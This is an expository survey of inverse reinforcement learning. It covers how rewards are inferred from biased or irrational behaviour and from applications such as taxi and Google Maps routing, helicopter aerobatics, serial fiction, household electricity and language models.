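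In one of the study's examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. She did not foresee that the doughnuts would tempt her. Her route would make no sense if she had wanted doughnuts all along, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. Beth has the same preferences but expects to be tempted, so she avoids the shop by taking a longer route to the café.

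As in Bayesian IRL, the observer computes a probability for each explanation, which here is a combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error. Several explanations often remain plausible. For example, Beth's detour also passes a noodle shop that may be closed. If it is, she may have taken the detour to avoid the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and gone to the café when she found the shop closed. In the second case, her false belief is about the state of the world rather than the effect of an action, but it still means that walking to the noodle shop did not lead to the outcome she expected.

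In a set of three trips, the person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, while a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Fifty people who saw the same trips were almost evenly divided, with 54% thinking the person preferred the café. The person in the drawings had no real preferences, so nobody's answer could be checked. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement for evaluating such algorithms.

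### Why simplicity is not enough

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which errors to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without restricting the possible errors. They represent how a person reasons, including their biases and false beliefs, as a *planner*, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The observer has to infer both the planner and the reward from the policy. Every reward is consistent with the observed behaviour, because some planner turns it into that behaviour.

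For a walker who always jumps, the possible explanations include the following.

| How the walker chooses | What the walker wants |
|---|---|
| Jumps, whatever the rewards are | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for jumping, 0 for staying |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for jumping, 0 for staying |
| Takes the best action, believing that p = 0.9 | 1 for the goal, −5 for the ditch |
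| Takes the worst action, believing that p = 0.9 | −1 for the goal, 5 for the ditch |

Changing the environment and watching again would not be enough to choose between such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and the ambiguity remains. A machine built to serve that person could therefore serve them badly. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward consistent with the person's behaviour.

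A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Their argument against it has three steps:

1. Any explanation that fits also produces the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. It therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
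2. Explanations like those in the top three rows need only that program and a few more lines, so they are among the simplest.
3. A realistic explanation also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are, so it is longer.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which a single symbol stands for the realistic explanation. The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures. The conjecture could be wrong, because a person's real goals and beliefs might be the most compact description of what they do. Even then, the realistic explanation would only tie with the top three rows. It would also still tie with its exact opposite in the last row, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to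 the program.

### Modest assumptions

Evidence about how a person reasons can sometimes decide between explanations of their behaviour. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is playing as if his were stronger. She calls his bet, which is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he will win. An observer who could inspect Alice's reasoning, and tell what each part of it referred to, might see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner.

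The observer could also watch Alice when she knows Bob's cards, which would remove the uncertainty about her beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this also relies on assumptions about how people behave. They call such assumptions *normative*, because the assumptions concern what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational, and observations alone cannot establish them. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives and mistakes.

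Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few normative assumptions will let the observer infer the rest from data. All the studies above make such assumptions. For example, Reddy and colleagues assume that players want to land between the flags, and Anderson and colleagues assume that servers want to win.

The observer may not have to specify the biases in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 2019 study that learns them with a flexible planner. The planner starts out rational apart from random errors, then adapts to a systematically irrational agent. Starting close to rationality steers the search away from explanations in which the agent always does the opposite of what it wants. The method would presumably work less well for someone whose behaviour is very far from rational.

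Changes in behaviour can also help, because people learn from experience. A walker who keeps landing in the ditch should eventually notice that half of their jumps fail. If they then stop jumping, the ditch must be worth −1 or less to them, and if they carry on, it must be worth at least −1. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how an observer can infer the reward of such a learner. They consider learners that gradually approach a soft-optimal policy, and *no-regret* learners, whose average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. They prove guarantees for several ways of inferring the reward, and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

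An observer can also leave the mistakes unexplained and only limit how much they cost, as Kim and colleagues do. The overconfident walker who values the ditch at −5 really loses 2 on average by jumping. An observer who knows that p is 0.5, and allows for a loss of up to ε, accepts any D for which

0.5 + 0.5D ≥ −ε, which means D ≥ −1 − 2ε

The true value of −5 just passes with ε = 2, but the observer would wrongly reject it with ε = 1. Suppose a second walker has the same preferences but never jumps, and the observer knows that not jumping is the best choice. D must then be at most −1. Together, the two walkers' behaviour shows that D is between −5 and −1, and the observer doesn't need to know what either walker believed about jumping.

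Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of accepted rewards, and that a varied enough group can reveal what an optimal demonstrator would, even if nobody in the group is close to optimal. They also construct cases in which the error stays fixed for maximum entropy IRL and for a method based on ranking the demonstrators, while the bound on their own method's error can be made as small as desired.

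These guarantees hold only if the limits on the losses do not exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues call their framework "model-free" because it does not model how demonstrators choose their actions, but the framework still uses the true transition model to calculate how much each demonstrator could have gained by acting differently.

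## Where rewards have been inferred in practice

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated demonstrators with a known reward, so researchers could compare the inferred reward with the true one. When the demonstrators are real people, the true reward is usually unknown, so researchers can only check whether the inferred reward predicts other choices, produces a good controller or predicts what people do when their circumstances change.

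Applications also differ greatly in how much anyone knows about the dynamics.

| Application | Demonstrations | Transition model | Result of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi routes | GPS records of taxi trips | Road map | Costs of road types and turns |
| Google Maps | Trips by users of the app | Road map | A reward for every road segment |
| Helicopter aerobatics | Flights by an expert pilot | Physical model fitted to flight data | Hand-set weights in 2006, a target path in 2010 |
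| Serial fiction | Readers' decisions to continue or stop | None; recorded next episodes | A reward for reading each episode |

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

For the 2008 version of maximum entropy IRL, Ziebart and colleagues turned the road map of the area around Pittsburgh into an MDP. The states are over 300,000 road segments, and the actions are about 900,000 moves from one segment to the next. A left turn always leads to the street on the left, so every transition has probability 1. The map also shows where each turn leads even if no driver in the data took it, so the effects of actions that drivers avoid don't have to be estimated from their behaviour.

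The demonstrations came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The researchers divided the GPS records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too roundabout or too noisy. They used a fifth of the rest for training and kept 7,403 for testing. Each trip ends at its destination, so each destination gives a slightly different MDP, but the same reward weights apply to all of them. The 22 features are the miles driven on each kind of road and the number of turns of each kind.

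The inferred weights can be read as penalties in seconds. For example, each road segment adds a fixed 1.4 seconds, which makes routes with many short segments less attractive. The table compares the routes each method predicted from the start and destination with the routes the drivers took.

| Method | Average share of distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
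| Fastest route, judging by road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Bayesian IRL's choice model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The 78.8% figure is the average share of a trip's distance predicted correctly, not the share of trips, so Rawat and Rust overstate the result when they describe it as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths. The improvement over choosing the fastest route is modest, since speed alone explains most of what taxi drivers do.

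The model can also be used to predict where a driver is going. For each possible destination, it calculates how likely the route so far would be if the driver were heading there, and combines this with how common the destination is. A driver who has gone a long way west is unlikely to be heading for a destination in the east. The calculation depends on the map as well as the reward, because it includes the roads still ahead.

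### Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to a worldwide network with 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation and tested on another 10 million from different dates. The features of each road segment include its length, surface, speed limit and expected travel time. The largest version of the reward has 360 million parameters and combines a neural network with a separate adjustment for every segment.

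For Google's route-finding, inferring a reward was more practical than learning a policy because a policy has to specify a different turn for each destination. The reward for a road segment doesn't depend on the destination, so Google can compute it once, store it and use a fast route-finding algorithm to answer each request.

The reported 16 to 24% improvement in "route quality" is an increase in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the user took. The comparison for mopeds and other two-wheelers covers only nine metropolitan areas because worldwide data were unavailable.

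| Method | Driving, nine areas | Two-wheelers, nine areas | Driving, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3 | 45.1 | 38.9 |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7 | 44.8 | 42.8 |
| IRL with a linear reward | 45.5 | 49.4 | – |
| IRL with the largest reward model | 50.3 | 55.6 | 49.6 |

The 16% and 24% are relative increases over the hand-tuned method. For driving worldwide, the increase is just under seven percentage points, and about half of the recommended routes still differ somewhere from the route the driver took. The measure doesn't show whether people arrived sooner or were happier with the route. Many people had probably followed a route the app suggested, in which case the model partly learned to reproduce Google's earlier recommendations.

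The separate adjustments improved accuracy much more than the choice of IRL algorithm did. Adding them to the neural network raised accuracy for driving in the nine areas from 46.3% to 50.3%. With the same reward model, the three best algorithms were within half a percentage point of each other. Barnes and colleagues call their algorithm's small lead statistically significant, but the p-values are 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

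Some of the largest adjustments corrected mistakes in the map. In Spokane, the map marked an undrivable stretch of road as drivable, and the model gave it a large negative reward. In Nottingham, the map treated a good route as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model offset the penalty for private roads with a large positive reward. Both changes improve the recommendations, but the Spokane one represents an error in the transition model as drivers' dislike of the road. If the city opened the road to cars, the inferred reward would still steer drivers away from it.

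Planning for every trial reward takes a lot of computation on a network this large. The algorithm therefore assumes that drivers are soft-optimal for the next H steps and take the best route from there. With no limit on H, this is maximum entropy IRL, while H = 1 gives Bayesian IRL and H = 0 gives maximum-margin planning. A horizon of ten steps trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL and gave the best accuracy, possibly because people compare nearby alternatives carefully and think only roughly about the rest of the journey. Training the worldwide model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

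Maximum entropy IRL can also break down on a road network, because it adds up the weights of all possible routes, including arbitrarily long detours, and this model has no discounting. Suppose every junction offers two ways to keep driving and each segment has a reward of −c. Each extra segment doubles the number of routes and multiplies the weight of each by exp(−c). If c is 0.69 or less, the total is infinite and the method has no solution. Barnes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition, and they had to choose the starting values and learning rates carefully to keep training stable.

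### Helicopter aerobatics

A helicopter's response to the controls depends on the airflow it creates, which is hard to measure or calculate. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) therefore learned the dynamics from recordings of a human pilot flying a radio-controlled helicopter. They used linear regression to fit a model that predicts the helicopter's acceleration from its velocity, rotation, orientation and control inputs.

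For the model used in flips and rolls, the pilot spent five minutes moving each control back and forth at different speeds, which gave much more varied data than ordinary good flying would have. The researchers could not let the program explore on its own, because trying unfamiliar actions would have crashed the helicopter. Instead, they found a controller that worked in simulation and tested it on the real machine. If it flew badly, they added the new recording to the data and fitted the model again. They never needed more than three rounds. The model only had to be accurate in the conditions that a reasonably good controller would encounter.

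The reward had 24 features, including the squared errors in position and speed and the squared changes in the controls. The researchers tried to find the weights with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm for matching feature expectations, but many of the intermediate weights it produced were unsafe to fly, because the algorithm offers no guarantees about individual candidates.

The researchers then set the reward weights by hand, "following the philosophy, but not the strict formulation" of IRL. They compared the helicopter's flight with the pilot's and changed the weights on the features that differed most. For the flip, they spent about an hour choosing weights in the simulator. With those weights, the real helicopter oscillated, which it did not do when the pilot flew it, so they increased the penalty for changing the controls.

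The resulting controllers flew continuous flips and rolls, as well as two kinds of "funnel", in which the helicopter circles at a steep tilt. In one funnel, it stayed within an average of about 1.5 metres of the intended path over twelve circuits. According to Abbeel and colleagues, expert pilots can keep that up for only one or two.

*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes a later system, in which an algorithm infers the path that the pilot was trying to fly. The pilot demonstrated each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers usually kept the best five or so. The algorithm treats each recording as an imperfect copy of the intended path, flown at an uneven speed and with some drift. It alternates between lining up the recordings in time and estimating the path they have in common. It uses a dynamics model to favour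 paths that the helicopter can follow, because a simple average of the recordings might be impossible to fly. It can also take advice from the pilot, such as that a flip should stay in one place.

Lining up the recordings also improved the dynamics model. The basic model, fitted to 20 minutes of flight data, made errors of up to 3g in vertical acceleration during aerobatics. These errors recurred at the same points in a manoeuvre, so the researchers could learn a correction for each point.

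The reward penalises deviations from a path that the algorithm infers. The researchers chose the size of the penalties themselves and found that a fairly wide range worked. They distinguish this approach from IRL, which infers a reward function instead of a path. A path reveals less than a reward function about what the pilot wants, because it doesn't show which deviations would be serious.

It nevertheless worked very well for flying the helicopter. The researchers had repeatedly failed to design a path by hand for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum, but the inferred path worked on the first attempt. In a full aerobatic display, the average position error was 3.29 metres on the first flight and fell to 1.75 metres after the researchers added the helicopter's own flights to the data.

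### Readers who can stop at any time

Readers deciding whether to continue a story have to guess how good the next episode will be. A full transition model would have to predict that episode's text, or at least what readers expect from it. Lee, Sudhir and Wang avoided building such a model in their 2026 study of serial fiction. According to Rawat and Rust, the study used adversarial IRL with neural networks that take the chapters' text as input, and learned from readers' recorded moves between episodes.

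With stopping as the anchor, the shaping function h in adversarial IRL is the value of each episode, −log π(stop|s) at a temperature of 1. The reward for reading is then

g(s, read) = log π(read|s) + h(s) − γ E[h(s')]

where s' is the reader's situation before the next decision.

Suppose 5% of readers stop before episode 7 and 1% of those who remain stop before episode 8, so h is 3.00 for episode 7 and 4.61 for episode 8. If readers knew that episode 8 would be better, then with γ = 0.9 the reward for reading episode 7 is −1.20, and they appear to put up with a dull or expensive episode to get to a better one. If they expected episode 8 to be no better than episode 7, the same stopping rate implies a reward of 0.25, meaning that they enjoyed episode 7 itself.

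The lower stopping rate could also mean that the less enthusiastic readers had already left. The study allows for differences between readers that the data do not record directly.

Lee and colleagues used the inferred rewards to compare ways of charging for episodes. They found that publishers could earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free, so that readers kept reading. Giving free access to people who were willing to pay could increase later purchases, because it helped them get through the weaker episodes.

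*Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a household's action as the change in its electricity consumption from one reading to the next. This makes part of the transition model exact, because the next consumption value is always the current value plus the action. The state also includes earlier consumption and a measure of how hot or cold it feels outdoors.

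This makes prediction simpler but leaves out what the electricity is for. The same increase might heat a room or dry the laundry, and the household presumably cares more about those results than about the meter reading. The paper also uses adversarial IRL, but sensibly describes the learned function as a compact representation of behaviour that is compatible with the data, rather than a direct measure of preferences.

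### Language models

A language model generates text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the transition model is known exactly, even for actions nobody has taken, because each action adds its token to the end of the text. Observers can try to infer a reward from text people have written, or from a trained model's outputs to find out what its training encouraged.

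Planning is difficult because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. An observer therefore has to work with samples, even though the dynamics are known.

Knowing the dynamics also doesn't remove the ambiguity in the reward. As in every other environment, the log-policy reward explains any model's behaviour perfectly. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state doesn't help, because the state is the text, which includes every token added so far. An observer can therefore rewrite any reward for adding a token as a reward for having the longer text.

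The total reward for a complete answer is easier to determine. If a soft-optimal model with a temperature of 1 gives answer y to prompt x, and there is no discounting, the shaping terms cancel and leave

log π(y|x) = r(x,y) − V(x)

where r(x,y) is the answer's total reward. The value V(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt. If the model gives answer A with probability 0.02 and answer B with probability 0.005, A's reward must be higher by log 4, or 1.39.

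That conclusion can be wrong if the model first learned to imitate ordinary text and only then received training with a reward. Such training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀. The best policy for that combined objective satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the solution in relative entropy IRL, with the original model as the baseline policy. Suppose the original model gave A with probability 0.04 and B with probability 0.001. Training halved the probability of A and multiplied that of B by five, so B's reward is higher by β log 10, or 2.3β. The model still prefers to write A, but only because A was so common to begin with. The calculation also assumes that training reached the best policy, which is at most approximately true in practice.

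Most reward models for language are instead trained on human comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the usual formula for the probability of choosing the first is

exp(r₁) / [ exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) ]

If people choose the first answer three times in four, its reward is higher by log 3, or 1.10. The denominator of the choice probability contains only the two answers shown. For a demonstration, it contains every answer the writer could have given, which is why IRL has to generate or plan for alternatives. Comparisons also give direct evidence about bad answers, and people can judge answers they could not have written. But demonstrations already exist in enormous quantities, as text written by people.

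The transition model is this simple only within a single answer, because in a conversation the next state also depends on the other person's reply. A writer trying to persuade someone chooses words for their expected effect on the reader, and the rule that each new token is added to the end of the text doesn't describe that effect.

### Tests under changed conditions

Both routing studies tested their rewards mainly on other trips through the same road network. Barnes and colleagues also tested rewards learned in one region on trips in other regions, and accuracy fell. They attribute this to local preferences. Another possible reason is that the same road type or speed limit may describe quite different roads in different countries.

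Ambiguity in the inferred reward causes fewer problems in road routing than in most applications. Suppose drivers lose some reward for every metre they climb and gain the same amount for every metre they descend. All routes between the same two places then have the same total reward from hills, so drivers' choices cannot reveal this preference. The preference also doesn't affect which route is best, even if the city closes some roads or opens new ones. The same is true of any potential-based shaping term attached to individual moves when there is no discounting.

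The helicopter studies tested the reward, the dynamics model and the controller together in real flight. This is a demanding test, but a successful flight does not show whether the reward would suit a different helicopter. The clearest case of reuse on a new task came in 2010, when Abbeel and colleagues used only demonstrations of flips to get the helicopter to fly the "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre.

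Rawat and Rust warn that a reward learned for self-driving cars in city traffic may fail in the countryside if it partly reflects how city traffic behaves. They also cite a 2024 study by Zhuang and colleagues in which inferred rewards worked well in driving situations absent from training.

Field experiments can test predictions about people directly. Researchers estimate the reward from the control group, use it to predict how the treatment group will behave, and check the prediction. According to Rawat and Rust, the study of serial fiction passed this test, as did a 2006 study by the economists Todd and Wolpin. A successful prediction is much better evidence than a good fit to the original data, because a reward that merely restates people's behaviour would usually fail to predict how they respond to a change. But it supports the reward only for the kind of change the experiment made. To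 predict what would happen if a new author took over a story, a publisher would still need to know what readers expected the new author's episodes to be like.
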